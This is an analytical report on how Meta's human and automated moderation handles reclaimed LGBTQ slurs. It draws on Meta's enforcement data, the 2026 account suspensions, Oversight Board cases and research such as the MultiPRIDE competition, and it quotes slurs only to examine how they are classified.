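In January 2025, Meta decided that its automated moderation would concentrate on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. For less severe violations, it would rely more on user reports before acting. It also loosened its rules on hateful conduct, for example by allowing users to call LGBTQ people mentally ill.

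Facebook took action on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that in December 2024, when the company was removing millions of posts a day, one or two in every ten actions may have been mistakes. Meta says it then halved its mistakes in the United States by raising thresholds, switching off some error-prone systems, and sometimes requiring several layers of review.

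Higher thresholds for automated flagging should help people who reclaim slurs. The digital rights group EFF condemned the looser rules but agreed that less automated flagging should, in theory, mean less wrongful censorship.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, was more worried about the reliance on user reports than about Meta's decision to end fact-checking, according to Fortune (2025). Later counts gave such worries some support. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that hateful comments aimed at American lawmakers rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000 after the change. Few of those are likely to be friendly banter. But lawmakers attract unusual amounts of abuse, and a busy political year could account for some of the increase.

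Meta reported that the prevalence of most kinds of violating content hardly changed. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, doubts that these figures reflect what people see, because the rules changed at the same time. An insult that broke the rules in December but not in February is no longer counted as a violation, though it remains on the site.

Relying on reports mainly changes which posts the system examines, because software can still act on reported posts. A greeting in a private group may go unreported because everyone there understands it, but the same greeting under a popular video can reach someone who dislikes the word or dislikes gay people and might report it. One of HateCheck's interviewees described this happening with "queer". Software could also protect such posts. Meta uses language models to take some reported posts out of the review queue when the models indicate with high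 confidence that a post breaks no rule, although it's unclear how often that happens to a post with a slur.

Meta has since begun publishing its enforcement precision, the share of its removals that were correct. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that a bug very briefly more than doubled false positives in late 2025. By mid-2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

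Meta also points out that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. But people post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of just 100 billion is 100 million.

None of these rates can show how often platforms wrongly remove reclaimed slurs. Suppose people post 50 permissible greetings containing a slur, and the platform removes 1,000 posts of all kinds, 90 of them wrongly. Its precision is 91% whether those 90 mistakes include five of the greetings (10%) or all 50.

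For hateful conduct, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives the number of posts Meta acted on, the number it found before users reported them, the number users appealed, and the number it restored. The report has no separate figures for slurs or for the groups authors belong to. Counting restored posts also misses some mistakes, because some people never appeal and some appeals fail.

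In late 2025 Meta retrained its reviewers, and its estimates of some kinds of violating content rose because the reviewers labelled samples differently. If Meta also calculates its precision figure from reviewers' labels, it would count a wrongful removal as correct whenever a reviewer mistook a reclaimed slur for an insult.

### The 2026 account suspensions

During 2026, LGBTQ venues, performers and organisations in many countries lost their Instagram accounts. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship of reproductive and sexual health content, documented more than 100 suspensions of queer and creative accounts in April, according to The Advocate's *Instagram censorship crackdown sparks alarm among LGBTQ+ creators*. QNews' *New global petition launched over Meta’s reported mass removal of LGBTQIA+ accounts* reports that the group had counted hundreds in more than 50 countries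 by November. Assigned Media's *Meta has a Censorship Problem* (2026) reports over fifty in a single week that month.

Many owners never learned why their pages were removed. Marty Sokol, who runs two queer Latin nightclubs in the Los Angeles area, found one club's page missing on New Year's Day. By June he had lost all his clubs' pages, and about a dozen staff members and promoters had lost theirs. He told the Los Angeles Times that he had posted nothing racier than party fliers suitable for children with their parents (*Why are queer L.A. nightclubs disappearing from Facebook and Instagram?*, 2026). The owner of another club, Catch One, estimated that its ticket sales fell by as much as 80%, according to Infobae's *Clubes queer y latinos de Los Ángeles perdieron hasta 80%* (2026).

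*Leather bars have a bone to pick with Meta’s moderation machine* (Jimenez Larios, 2026) found that some bars in San Francisco got their pages back within a day, others only after a public outcry, and some never.

When Meta named a rule, it usually concerned sex or exploitation. Watermark Out News' *Orlando LGBTQ+ businesses say Instagram accounts were wrongly removed* (2026) reports that a burlesque group lost its account for "illegal adoption", "prostitution" and "human sex trafficking". The nightclub SAVOY lost its account under the policy on human exploitation. Its owner denies the charge and says Meta never identified an offending post. In OUT FRONT Magazine's *GLAAD Launches Campaign Demanding Meta Halt Wave of LGBTQ+ Account Suspensions*, the president of a gay bar in Austin complains that Meta flagged a photo of a smiling drag queen but left up photos of dancers wearing very little.

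These cases therefore shouldn't count as misread slurs. Mistaking a drag photo for an advertisement for sex may have the same cause as mistaking a greeting for an insult, if both systems have learned to associate LGBTQ people with rule-breaking. But this is a guess, because outsiders haven't been able to test the software. News coverage makes the two kinds of error easy to confuse. For example, Star Observer's *Meta Has Allegedly Suspended Hundreds Of LGBTQIA+ And Sexual Health Accounts* describes the suspensions alongside an Oversight Board ruling on a single Brazilian post that did involve Meta's exception for reclaimed slurs.

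A Meta spokesperson said that everybody on its platforms "is subject to the same set of rules" and called claims of enforcement based on group affiliation baseless. The company linked the spring suspensions to its rules on sexual solicitation. It said that most of the 51 accounts named in a widely shared post were active again and that three had never existed. It also acknowledged suspending some accounts by mistake and said it had quickly restored them.

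The denial is a better response to a charge of deliberate discrimination than to one of uneven error. A company can apply the same rule to everyone and still use software that makes more mistakes about drag queens than about ballet dancers. The many restored accounts suggest that errors were common, but they don't show whether those errors affected LGBTQ accounts more than others.

Repro Uncensored's count can't settle this either, because the group looks for censored accounts of particular kinds and has no matching count for other businesses. A fair test would compare gay nightclubs with straight nightclubs of similar size that post similar photos. Other people lost accounts too. El HuffPost's *La IA de Meta borró miles de cuentas por error* describes ordinary users whom Instagram wrongly accused of sharing child sexual abuse material, and a petition against unjust bans with more than 66,000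 signatures. Sokol noticed that West Hollywood, a neighbouring city with many gay bars, seemed unaffected, and he suspects the problem may have nothing to do with gay nightlife.

Some of the year's losses had a known cause. In September, Meta disabled the accounts of about a dozen Turkish LGBTQ organisations because a Turkish court ordered it to. The organisations lost their audiences, as the nightclubs did, but not because of a classifier error.

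Many owners blame artificial intelligence, and the timing gives them some reason to. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would shift to more advanced AI systems and rely less on outside contractors. Meta claims that AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than human moderators and finds up to 10% more violations, though El HuffPost notes that the company didn't explain where the figures came from. Even if the figures are right, AI could make more mistakes in total if it checks many more posts than people did. But Sokol lost his first page two months before the announcement, so the new systems can't explain every case unless Meta was already testing them on live accounts.

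### Software, reviewers and hostile reports

A user whose post is removed may see only the name of a policy. The notice can be the same whether software found and deleted the post, software deleted it after someone reported it, or a human reviewer misjudged it. Users try to work out which of these happened, but most of the clues fit several explanations.

Heavens 2 Betsy's joke is unusually informative because a white friend had sent her the same text-only post, and the friend's copy stayed up. She suspects that keywords set off an automated system, but a classifier that scored only the post would have given both copies the same score. The different outcomes must have come from something else, such as a viewer's report, a past violation, information about her account that the software used, or two reviewers judging the joke differently.

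The timing of the removals doesn't show what caused them either. Meta removed the accounts of SAVOY and another Orlando club, Anthem, two days after the city's Pride celebration. Anthem's owner believes that malicious groups are exploiting Meta's classifiers. Pride would have drawn hostile people's attention to the clubs, which fits his theory. But the clubs also would have posted more photos of dancers and drag queens because of Pride, giving a faulty classifier more chances to make a mistake.

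Companies can also give conflicting explanations. Eventbrite first told Jaffe that its Trust & Safety department had flagged her show, then called the problem a "technical issue" after her fans complained. Jaffe believes that someone hostile to queer people may have reported her. Instagram apologized to SAVOY's owner and said it had found no violation, then sent a notice that it had permanently disabled the account. These contradictory messages suggest that Instagram's process was poorly coordinated, but they don't show who or what made either decision.

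Hostile reports can make a neutral system look biased. In an invented example, a platform examines only reported posts and wrongly removes a quarter of the permissible ones, whichever group posted them. If users report 4% of drag performers' permissible posts and 0.5% of comedians', the performers lose 1% of their permissible posts and the comedians lose 0.125%.

The performers are eight times as likely to lose a post, although the software errs at the same rate on each group's reported posts. Retraining it to treat drag and comedy alike would change nothing, but limiting the effect of coordinated reports could help a great deal. In their petition to Meta, GLAAD, All Out and Repro Uncensored blame both inaccurate automation and mass reporting. Both may contribute, but they need different fixes.

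The platform could separate them using its own records. For each removal, it would need to know who or what first flagged the post, how many people reported it, what score it received, and whether a person confirmed the decision. The Oversight Board can sometimes obtain part of this information, and its *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes investigating the design of Meta's automated systems through individual cases.

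The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users there a right to an explanation when a platform removes their content, including whether it used automation. A performer in Lisbon could therefore learn more about a removal than one in Orlando. But even if she learned that the platform had used automation, she still wouldn't know whether the software had reacted to a slur, a photo or her account's history.

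## Oversight Board cases on reclaimed slurs

The Oversight Board can ask Meta who flagged a removed post and what the moderator saw. Its decisions from 2022 to 2026 cover nine posts that contained reclaimed slurs or something close to them. Meta admitted that it had been wrong to remove all nine posts.

### Meta's rule

Meta removes content that "describes or negatively targets people with slurs". The ban covers describing people as well as attacking them, so someone who proudly uses a slur for themself breaks it unless an exception applies. Meta allows self-referential and empowering use, and it allows people to repeat a slur to condemn it or report on it. In every case the speaker's intention must be clear.

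When Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025, it kept the exception for reclaimed slurs and left the f-slur on its list of banned words, as the Oversight Board noted that April. The version of the policy that the Board quoted in 2022 already required people to "clearly indicate their intent", though the Board has since treated the requirement for clear intent as new. The current wording is arguably a little more lenient, because intent can be clear even if the speaker doesn't state it.

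Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to respond to the Board's wider recommendations. For a full decision, the Board questions Meta and takes public comments. If Meta admits its mistake early, the Board may instead issue a summary decision, which is short and sets no precedent.

### Five reviews of one Arabic post

In November 2021, an Instagram account about queer Arab culture shared a post with several images, each showing a word that Arabic speakers use to insult effeminate men. In the caption, written in Arabic and English, the user explained that they had been called one of these words, did not "condone or encourage" the words, and wanted to reclaim their power.

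According to the Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words*, users reported the post twice within three hours, once for nudity or sexual activity and once for sexual solicitation. One moderator left it up, but another removed it as hate speech. The author appealed, and a third restored it. Then another user reported it as hate speech, a fourth moderator removed it again, and a fifth rejected the author's second appeal.

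Five moderators, all fluent in Arabic, reviewed the post, and three of them made the wrong decision. Software helped choose which moderators received the post, but people made every decision. The post's meaning was clear because its author had stated its purpose in two languages.

Meta couldn't explain the mistakes because it doesn't require moderators to record their reasons. It finally restored the post because an employee happened to notice the removal and asked for an internal review. The Board pointed out that employees are less likely to notice mistaken removals of posts in languages other than English, or from groups with few members on Meta's staff.

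The account's owner told the Board that homophobic trolls mass-reported its posts. Separate reviews of each report give trolls an advantage, even if the moderators are fairly accurate. In an invented example, each moderator has a 10% chance of wrongly removing a permissible post. If $n$ reports each lead to a new review, the chance that at least one moderator removes it is

$$1 - 0.9^n,$$

which is 10% after one report and 65% after ten. This assumes that moderators make their mistakes independently and leaves out appeals. A platform could reduce the risk by letting an earlier decision in the post's favour stand.

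Meta restored the post on the grounds that it condemned and discussed the slurs. The Board agreed and found that the post also used them in an empowering way.

### A caption and a poem

On April 23, 2025, the Oversight Board issued a summary decision in the case of a drag performer who called themselves a "faggy martyr" in a post. Meta concluded that the performer had used the f-slur to refer to themselves and in an explicitly positive context. Few cases are simpler, because the account holder, the speaker and the person described are the same.

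The next case was harder to interpret. In January 2025, a few days after Argentina's president, Javier Milei, criticised the "LGBT agenda" in a speech, an Instagram user in the country posted a poem across eight images of text. In it, the user attacked the government and urged readers to protest. In the second image, the user suggested that readers might feel unaffected because they weren't gay, trans, female, retired or students, and used slurs for gay and trans people.

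According to the Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, no user reported the post. A day after it appeared, Meta's software flagged the second of its eight images and sent it to a moderator, who could not see the others and decided that it broke the rules. Meta removed that image, left the rest of the poem up, and recorded a strike against the account. A second reviewer rejected the user's appeal. The software did not flag the fourth image, which repeated one of the slurs.

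After the Board selected the case, Meta's policy experts read all eight images and restored the missing one. They decided that the poem used the slurs to condemn Milei's government. The Board thought the poem also condemned bystanders and qualified as empowering use, but admitted that it did not fit neatly into any one exception. The poem is therefore weaker evidence about reclaimed slurs than the drag performer's caption.

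Seeing the whole poem might not have changed the moderator's decision. Meta generally tells moderators not to guess what a speaker means, because guessing invites bias and inconsistent decisions. They may consider intent when it is "clear on the face of the content", and Meta gave the example of a post stating "I denounce the use of [slur]". Poems rarely state their intent so explicitly. The Board concluded that either the hidden images or the guidance on intent would have been enough to cause the wrong decision.

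Meta's concern about consistency is reasonable. Annotators from the same group often disagree about the same post, so moderators guessing at intent probably would too. But a rule that works best when people state their intention in a set phrase favours those who know the phrase.

In 2022, Instagram could not remove images from a carousel individually, so Meta took down a whole carousel of images of Arabic words over an alleged violation in one. The Board called that disproportionate. By 2025 Meta could remove a single image, which kept most of the poem up but created a new problem, a gap that readers might not notice.

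### An image without a slur

Meta mistakenly removed an image that contained no slur from a nine-image Brazilian carousel posted in September 2025, according to the Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*. The carousel honoured older women who had lived with their partners for decades while others called the relationship a close friendship. Two of the other images contained a Portuguese slur for lesbians, which the author said she was reclaiming.

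Meta restored the image for that reason, and added that the carousel presented the word positively. The Board lists the case among Meta's failures to apply its exception for reclaimed slurs, but an image without a slur doesn't need the exception. Perhaps software detected the slur and Meta removed the wrong image. A classifier could also have flagged the image for its subject, as commercial moderation services did with harmless texts that mentioned LGBTQ people. The Board published no record of the review, so both explanations are guesses.

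### Five posts in five languages

In June 2026 the Board published a summary decision on five more posts from between April and November 2025. Meta restored all five after the Board brought the appeals to its attention.

| Language and country | Post | Meta's reason for restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Greek, Greece | A podcast clip in which a trans drag queen describes her walk and clothes with a word equivalent to the f-slur | The speaker was referring to herself |
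| Turkish, Germany | A gay person's video of a walk through Berlin | The speaker was referring to themself |
| Spanish, Ecuador | A comment calling a friend "my cholo", a word people have used to demean Indigenous and mestizo people | Ecuadorians often use the word endearingly |
| English, United States | A rap battle containing the n-word and "cracker" | The rappers used the slurs about themselves |
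| Hindi, India | A history of Udaiya Chamar, who fought British rule | The video raised awareness of the history of Dalits, a group at the bottom of the caste system |

"Chamar" is a slur against Dalits that many of them have reclaimed. It is also part of the revolutionary's name, so a system that flagged posts for the word alone would flag almost any video or other account of his life.

Of the five, the Ecuadorian comment is the closest to a friend's greeting that a stranger could also use as an insult. Meta judged it by how Ecuadorians often use "cholo", and the Board's decision doesn't mention any information about the writer. Any text-only rule has to make the same kind of guess, based on how often people use a word each way.

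### The rap battle

The American video is the hardest case. It opens with a clip from an earlier battle, in which a Black rapper repeatedly uses the n-word. His white opponent then performs the same sequence but replaces the n-word with "cracker", a slur for white people.

The Black rapper's lines are a familiar kind of in-group use. The white rapper also belongs to the group that his chosen slur targets, and Meta pointed to first-person phrases such as "one of my crackers". Meta calls the context "comparable". The grammar is comparable, but the two words have very different histories. On Jeshion's account, the n-word became a sign of solidarity among people who face discrimination, and it is doubtful that "cracker" has a similar meaning among white rappers. Bianchi's account doesn't fit well either, because the white rapper is echoing his opponent, not a bigot. He seems to be answering a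 verse while avoiding the n-word, which would be an out-group use from him.

The case also depends on whether self-reference alone qualifies for the exception. Meta's policy permits slurs used "self-referentially or in an empowering way", so self-reference is enough. In the drag performer's case, however, the Board described the exception as covering slurs used self-referentially *and* in an expressly positive context. Under that version, someone would also have to decide whether a line in a rap battle is positive.

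The user who posted the video called it "a friendly, artistic exchange", and the battle resembles the ritual insults that Labov studied in Harlem. Meta's policy allows satire but has no exception for play insults, so the white rapper's first-person phrasing mattered a lot. If he had just as playfully called a white opponent "cracker", Meta's reasoning would have been harder to apply.

Information about the account might not help either, because the person who posted the video may not be one of the rappers. Similarly, the Greek clip came from an account sharing someone else's interview. To apply the exception, a moderator or model would need to work out who is speaking in the video and which group each speaker belongs to. A transcript without the speakers' names would make that even harder.

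### Where the mistakes happened

The Board published the review history of only two of the nine posts, the Arabic words and the poem. People decided to remove both, and five of the seven human reviews before the users appealed to the Board reached the wrong result. For the other seven posts, the Board reports that Meta removed them but not whether a person or software made the decision. These cases are therefore better evidence of human error than of classifier error.

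Software still contributed to the poem's removal by choosing the image that the moderator saw. A language model would not have done better if it had received only that image. The Board asked Meta to build tools that assess a post as a whole, and human reviewers also need to see the whole post.

The Arabic post fell under two of Meta's regional word lists, one for Arabic and one for the Maghreb in north-west Africa. After the Board took the case, Meta reviewed the word "zamel", removed it from the Arabic list and kept it on the Maghreb list. It had apparently been treating a regional slur as a general one. The Board also couldn't tell whether Meta removed a word everywhere once it appeared on one region's list, which matters to people who use a language outside the region where it is mainly spoken, such as Turkish speakers in Berlin.

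More precise lists would help when a word is an insult in one country and harmless in another. They would do little for the Greek and Turkish posts, whose words are slurs in those languages, because even if a list records an exception, someone still has to recognise when it applies.

Moderators had little guidance for doing that. In 2022, Meta gave them detailed instructions only in English, because it wanted uniform enforcement and all its moderators spoke English. The Board objected that the instructions often relied on the structure of American English, which may not carry over to Arabic. Translating them seems sensible, but the case doesn't show that it would have prevented the mistakes, because two of the five moderators reached the right decision, presumably with the same English instructions.

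### Nine reversals, no error rate

All nine removals turned out to be mistakes partly because of how the Board chose its cases. It issues a summary decision only after Meta has admitted an error, and it selected the Arabic post and the poem to examine wrongful removals. The same nine cases could have come from a platform that rarely makes this mistake or from one that often does. If people posted 100,000 permissible reclaimed slurs, a platform that wrongly removed 1% of them would make 1,000 mistakes, and one that removed 40% would make 40,000.

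The cases also leave out users who never appealed, as well as reclaimed slurs that Meta correctly left up. They include no abusive posts whose authors falsely claimed to be reclaiming a word, so they can't be used to judge how far a moderator should trust that claim. The Board noted that only one of the five posts in the 2026 decision was in English. That is a good reason to look at other languages, but without the number of posts and appeals in each language, it doesn't show that Meta makes more mistakes in them.

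The selection of cases matters much less for learning how mistakes happen. One case is enough to show that a moderator judged a poem by one of its eight images, which no outside test of a classifier could have found. But Meta refused to let the Board disclose when moderators can see a full carousel, and some of the practices Meta described in 2022 may have changed.

### Audits and appeals

An error rate would have to come from Meta's own records. In its 2021 Wampum Belt decision, about Indigenous art, the Oversight Board asked Meta to measure how accurately it applies the exceptions to its hate speech policy, including the one for reclaimed slurs. Meta objected that it had no easy way to find a sample of such posts. It later assessed its accuracy and gave the Board precision figures, and the Board now counts the recommendation as implemented. But as the Board describes them, those figures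 cover the hate speech policy as a whole, so, like Meta's published precision rates, they can't show how often Meta wrongly removes reclaimed slurs.

In September 2024, the Board asked Meta to publish its internal audits of human and automated moderation in a form comparable across languages or regions. Meta first agreed in part and offered to share worldwide accuracy data with the Board in confidence. It then postponed the assessment because it was shifting towards user reports. More recently, Meta launched an early version of a new system for measuring accuracy and promised to share results as the system matures, but it had not shared any by June 2026.

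In two older recommendations, the Board asked Meta to let users say in an appeal that their post falls under an exception, and to get such appeals to human reviewers sooner. Users on Facebook and Instagram can now add context to an appeal, but the Board considers this recommendation only partially implemented because Meta hasn't told it which countries and languages have the feature. Meta was still assessing whether faster human review was feasible in its latest update, which covers the first half of 2025. A performer can therefore explain that a caption was about themself, but has no assurance that a person will read the explanation soon.

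The poem led the Board to recommend letting moderators see every image in a carousel. In *Poem About Political Protests in Argentina* (2025), Meta agreed only to explore this. It argued that reviewers can judge many images without seeing the rest, and that showing them more would slow reviews and could create backlogs. It might reserve the full view for teams that specialise in context. That would save time, but it would have helped the poet only if someone had first realised, from the second image alone, that the poem needed such a team.

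The Board also asked for a process to test moderation whenever Meta introduces or changes a type of post. Meta replied that it already does this and would give no further updates. The Board answered that Meta had published nothing to show that it does.

Meta reports that it has committed to implementing, or to exploring whether it can implement, 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. That figure presumably includes the carousel recommendation. In its progress report for the second half of 2025, Meta also counts recommendations as "complete" if it carried them out only in part. The Board, however, counted 73 recommendations as still in progress in May 2026, some of them since 2023.

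### The consultation on language models

The Board's four co-chairs cautiously welcomed Meta's plan, announced in March 2026, to use more advanced AI in moderation. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues wrote that the plan could reduce wrongful removals and give users better explanations. They also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humor and coded language, and urged Meta to publish tests of how its models perform in different cultures.

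On October 1, 2026, the Oversight Board asked for public comments on how platforms should use language models in content moderation. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks how these models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when they should pass a post to a person, and how to test them. The Board will also draw on early access to Meta's new system. Outside researchers would learn a lot from that access, but it is confidential, so the Board may not be able to publish all its findings.

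None of the questions mentions reclaimed slurs, though several concern context and bias. The nine posts could serve as a small test. A model that left up everything would pass it, so each post would need to be paired with one that uses the same word as an insult. The test would also need new examples, because the Board's decisions, like HateCheck's texts, are public.

CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, raised the opposite concern in the consultation. It described an AI-generated video that celebrated the Holocaust and used a juice-box emoji to represent Jews, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". It also warned that humor and disclaimers can make hateful posts look harmless.

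A disclaimer was some of the best evidence for allowing the Arabic post. But harassers can copy statements such as "I'm reclaiming this word" if a model learns to treat them as evidence of acceptable use. A model that learns to treat them as suspicious will penalise people for making their intentions clear, even though Meta asks them to do so in its policy.

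## Tests of remedies: speaker information, community labels and appeals

The most direct remedy for misread reclaimed slurs is to give classifiers more examples of them. Zsisku, Zubiaga and Dubossarsky (2024) tried this in English in *Hate Speech Detection and Reclaimed Language*. *ReCLAIM Project* (Cuccarini, Draetta and colleagues, 2024) credits them with the first hate speech dataset devoted to reclaimed slurs. Zsisku and colleagues used this dataset to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on new examples.

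Fine-tuning of this kind should reduce false positives on reclaimed posts, but a fair test also has to count missed abuse.

### The MultiPRIDE competition

In early 2026, 19 teams entered MultiPRIDE, a competition to recognise reclaimed LGBTQ terms in Italian, Spanish and English posts. Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues organised it and collected 4,983 posts, reusing tweets and Reddit comments from Zsisku's collection for the English part (*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, 2026). Five native speakers judged whether each post used the term in a reclaimed way, and the majority decided. Teams trained their systems on 60% of the posts, and the organisers tested them on the rest.

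The organisers ranked systems by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for reclaimed and non-reclaimed posts. A program that labelled every post "not reclaimed" would score between 0.45 and 0.48, depending on the language. The organisers' baseline was a version of BERT fine-tuned separately for each language. The counts in the table follow from the published precision and recall figures.

| | Italian | Spanish | English |
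|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Reclaimed | 346 (19%) | 221 (15%) | 147 (9%) |
| Annotator agreement (alpha) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Baseline, text only | 0.873 | 0.700 | 0.576 |
| Best system, text only | 0.898 | 0.778 | 0.642 |
| Reclaimed test posts it recognised | 110 of 139 | 52 of 88 | 22 of 59 |
| Other test posts it called reclaimed | 15 of 586 | 28 of 497 | 45 of 626 |
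| Baseline, with author's biography | 0.898 | 0.697 | – |
| Best system, with author's biography | 0.902 | 0.738 | – |

The Italian result looks good enough to be useful. In English, the winning system missed most of the reclaimed posts and was wrong about two-thirds of the posts it labeled as reclaimed.

English also had the fewest reclaimed examples and the lowest agreement between annotators, and some of its labels are doubtful. In one post labelled as reclaimed, the writer says they use "tranny" only when working on cars, and that trans people and drag queens are too fabulous to have their descriptions abbreviated. The writer uses the word to mean a car's transmission and declines to use it for people. A system that reasonably labelled this post "not reclaimed" would have been marked wrong.

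### Easy words and hard ones

The Italian score probably overstates how well the systems recognise reclamation. In the Italian test set, "trans" appeared in 451 non-reclaimed posts and five reclaimed ones. The word is usually neutral, so most of those 451 posts may not have been abusive. Annotators judged every post containing "forcio" or its variants to be reclaimed. These respell "frocio", the Italian equivalent of the f-slur, with two letters swapped. A system could therefore label many test posts correctly by memorising which label usually goes with each word.

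"Frocio" and its plural are a harder test, with 43 reclaimed posts and 105 others. "Ricchione", another slur for gay men, was split almost evenly between the two. Separate scores for these words would have shown more clearly whether a system could tell a greeting from an insult, but Ferrando and colleagues did not publish them.

The organisers also favoured posts containing words such as "pride", "rainbow" or "queer", because such posts were more likely to include reclaimed uses. They acknowledge that this could let systems rely on superficial clues. The selection also favours pride reclamation over insular reclamation, which leaves fewer clues in the text.

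Simple methods did well under these conditions. *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE* (Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza, 2026) reports strong results from counting words and short strings of letters. Large language models had less success. Systems that used them for classification won only one of the five contests, the English one, where the winning team used Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku. But few teams tried such models, and one of the models tried had only half a billion parameters, so the competition is weak evidence of how the best models available now would perform.

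In an earlier Italian experiment, Cuccarini and colleagues tested the language model Qwen on 1,742 tweets, 168 of which contained reclaimed slurs. They tried four prompts and gave the model no training examples. Macro F1 ranged from 0.43 to 0.58. The best prompt listed the words to look for and reached 82% accuracy, although always answering "not reclaimed" would have reached 90%. The three expert annotators also had trouble, and about 31% of the tweets they disagreed on contained "frocia", a feminine form of "frocio" that began as a reclaimed word and so has no older use as an insult to compare it with.

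### Choosing which mistakes to make

A system's rank doesn't show which kind of mistake it makes. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) describes a system that used only the text of posts. It translated training posts with reclaimed slurs into other languages and back to create more examples, converted each post into 1,024 numbers representing its meaning, and passed these to a small neural network. The team then chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on a separate sample.

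In Spanish, Challenger recognised 77 of the 88 reclaimed test posts but also wrongly labelled 132 of the other 497 as reclaimed. The winning system recognised only 52 but wrongly labelled just 28. Using Challenger instead would protect 25 more reclaimed posts and excuse 104 more of the others. If all 104 were insults, this would be worthwhile only if a wrongful removal were more than four times as bad as a missed insult. Excusing neutral posts would do no harm, but MultiPRIDE's labels don show how many of the 104 were neutral, because "not reclaimed" covers both neutral posts and insults.

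### Rules about how a slur is used

Some remedies check how a slur is used instead of who used it. *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection* (2022) proposes checking whether a text is about its own author and, if it is, overriding a verdict of hate speech. This would protect the drag performer who called themself a "faggy martyr", and it needs no account data. But it would not protect someone who greets a friend with a slur, and a harasser who learned the rule could exploit it by applying the slur to himself at the start of an attack.

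Another remedy is to prompt a model to reason about whether hateful language is being used or mentioned. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024), this reduced wrongful flags on counter-speech, with only a marginal loss in catching real hate. This is encouraging for people who quote abuse to criticise it. But a friend who greets someone with the f-slur is using the word, not quoting it, so the same prompt might make the model more confident that the greeting is hateful.

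### Adding the author's biography

For Italian and Spanish, MultiPRIDE teams could also enter systems that used the author's Twitter biography. The organisers expected this to help. In a previous EVALITA competition on detecting opinions in tweets, information about the author and the tweet's context had led to large gains.

Biographies made little difference to the best Italian result and did not help in Spanish. Of the 24 runs, including baselines, that were scored both with and without biographies, 15 did worse with them. The largest gain was about 0.03 and the largest loss about 0.15. The best Italian system with biographies recognised seven more reclaimed posts than the best text-only system but made seven more mistakes on other posts, so each misjudged 44 of 725 posts.

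Several teams blamed the biographies, many of which contained text like "Music lover" or "Madrid". One team suggested that this text diluted the useful words in the tweet. Another had trained its model on text without emojis, which are common in biographies. The choice of posts may also have mattered, because a biography adds little to a tweet that already mentions pride.

The result is therefore evidence against the simple fix of attaching the speaker's biography and retraining the model. Reliable information about the speaker may still help. In the QueerReclaimLex experiment, a plain statement that the author was in-group helped Llama 2 once the prompt included worked examples.

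### A system that guesses who belongs

Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to extract more information from the biographies. They first gave a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, each tweet and biography and asked whether the user belonged to the LGBT community. The model classified the user as a member in about 40% of the Italian and Spanish examples, although annotators had labelled fewer than 20% as reclaimed.

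The researchers then trained one BERT-like model, the user encoder, to reproduce these guesses, and a second, the text encoder, to recognise reclaimed slurs. Each turns a post and biography into a list of numbers, $h_{\text{user}}$ or $h_{\text{text}}$. The system combines the two lists as

$$h = g \odot h_{\text{text}} + (1-g) \odot h_{\text{user}},$$

where $g$ is a list of weights between 0 and 1 that the system calculates for each post, and $\odot$ means multiplying the lists item by item. If the weights are close to 1, the text encoder dominates. If they are close to 0, the user encoder does.

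On development data, the combined system scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for an ordinary model that read the same tweets and biographies. These differences were not statistically significant, so the extra encoder had no measurable benefit. On the official Italian test, the team's better run scored 0.856, below the organisers' baseline of 0.898.

The system also classified some openly hostile tweets as reclaimed. In one, the writer hoped that the coronavirus would clean out a crowd of gay men and lesbians, whom he described with the Italian f-slur. Tedeschini and Fasulo suggest that the user encoder may have outweighed the hostility of the text, but they could not establish the cause. If they are right, users whose profiles look in-group could post abuse that the system accepts as reclaimed speech.

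### The value of knowing who is speaking

The user encoder matched DeepSeek's guesses 75% of the time in Italian and 79% in Spanish. Nobody asked the users whether those guesses were right, so the encoder's accuracy about real people is unknown.

Even guessing membership with 79% accuracy might not reduce moderation errors. In the earlier example of 80 greetings and 20 identically worded insults, leaving everything up results in 20 errors. Suppose a system guesses membership correctly 79% of the time for both groups, leaves up posts by apparent members and removes the rest. It would wrongly remove about 17 greetings and miss about four insults, for a total of 21 errors. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the system is no better than leaving everything up.

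If a missed insult is twice as bad as a wrongful removal, leaving everything up causes 40 units of harm and guessing causes about 25. Guessing also makes fewer errors where greetings and insults are equally common, 21 instead of 50. The value of guessing depends on its accuracy, how common abuse is and how the platform weighs the errors.

The harm to privacy is harder to quantify. To exempt in-group speakers, a platform would have to estimate the sexuality, gender identity or race of everyone who uses a listed word. If these estimates leaked, they could put people in danger, particularly where being gay is a crime, and an incorrect estimate could be as dangerous as a correct one. Moderation decisions could also reveal the estimates. If a platform leaves up one person's post but removes an identical post by someone else, other users may conclude that it has classified the first person as gay.

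Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge risks to privacy and consent, and a risk of stereotyping. They used the guesses only for training and published no results about individual users. Those are reasonable safeguards for a research project, but a platform that applied the method to live posts would make a decision about a particular person each time.

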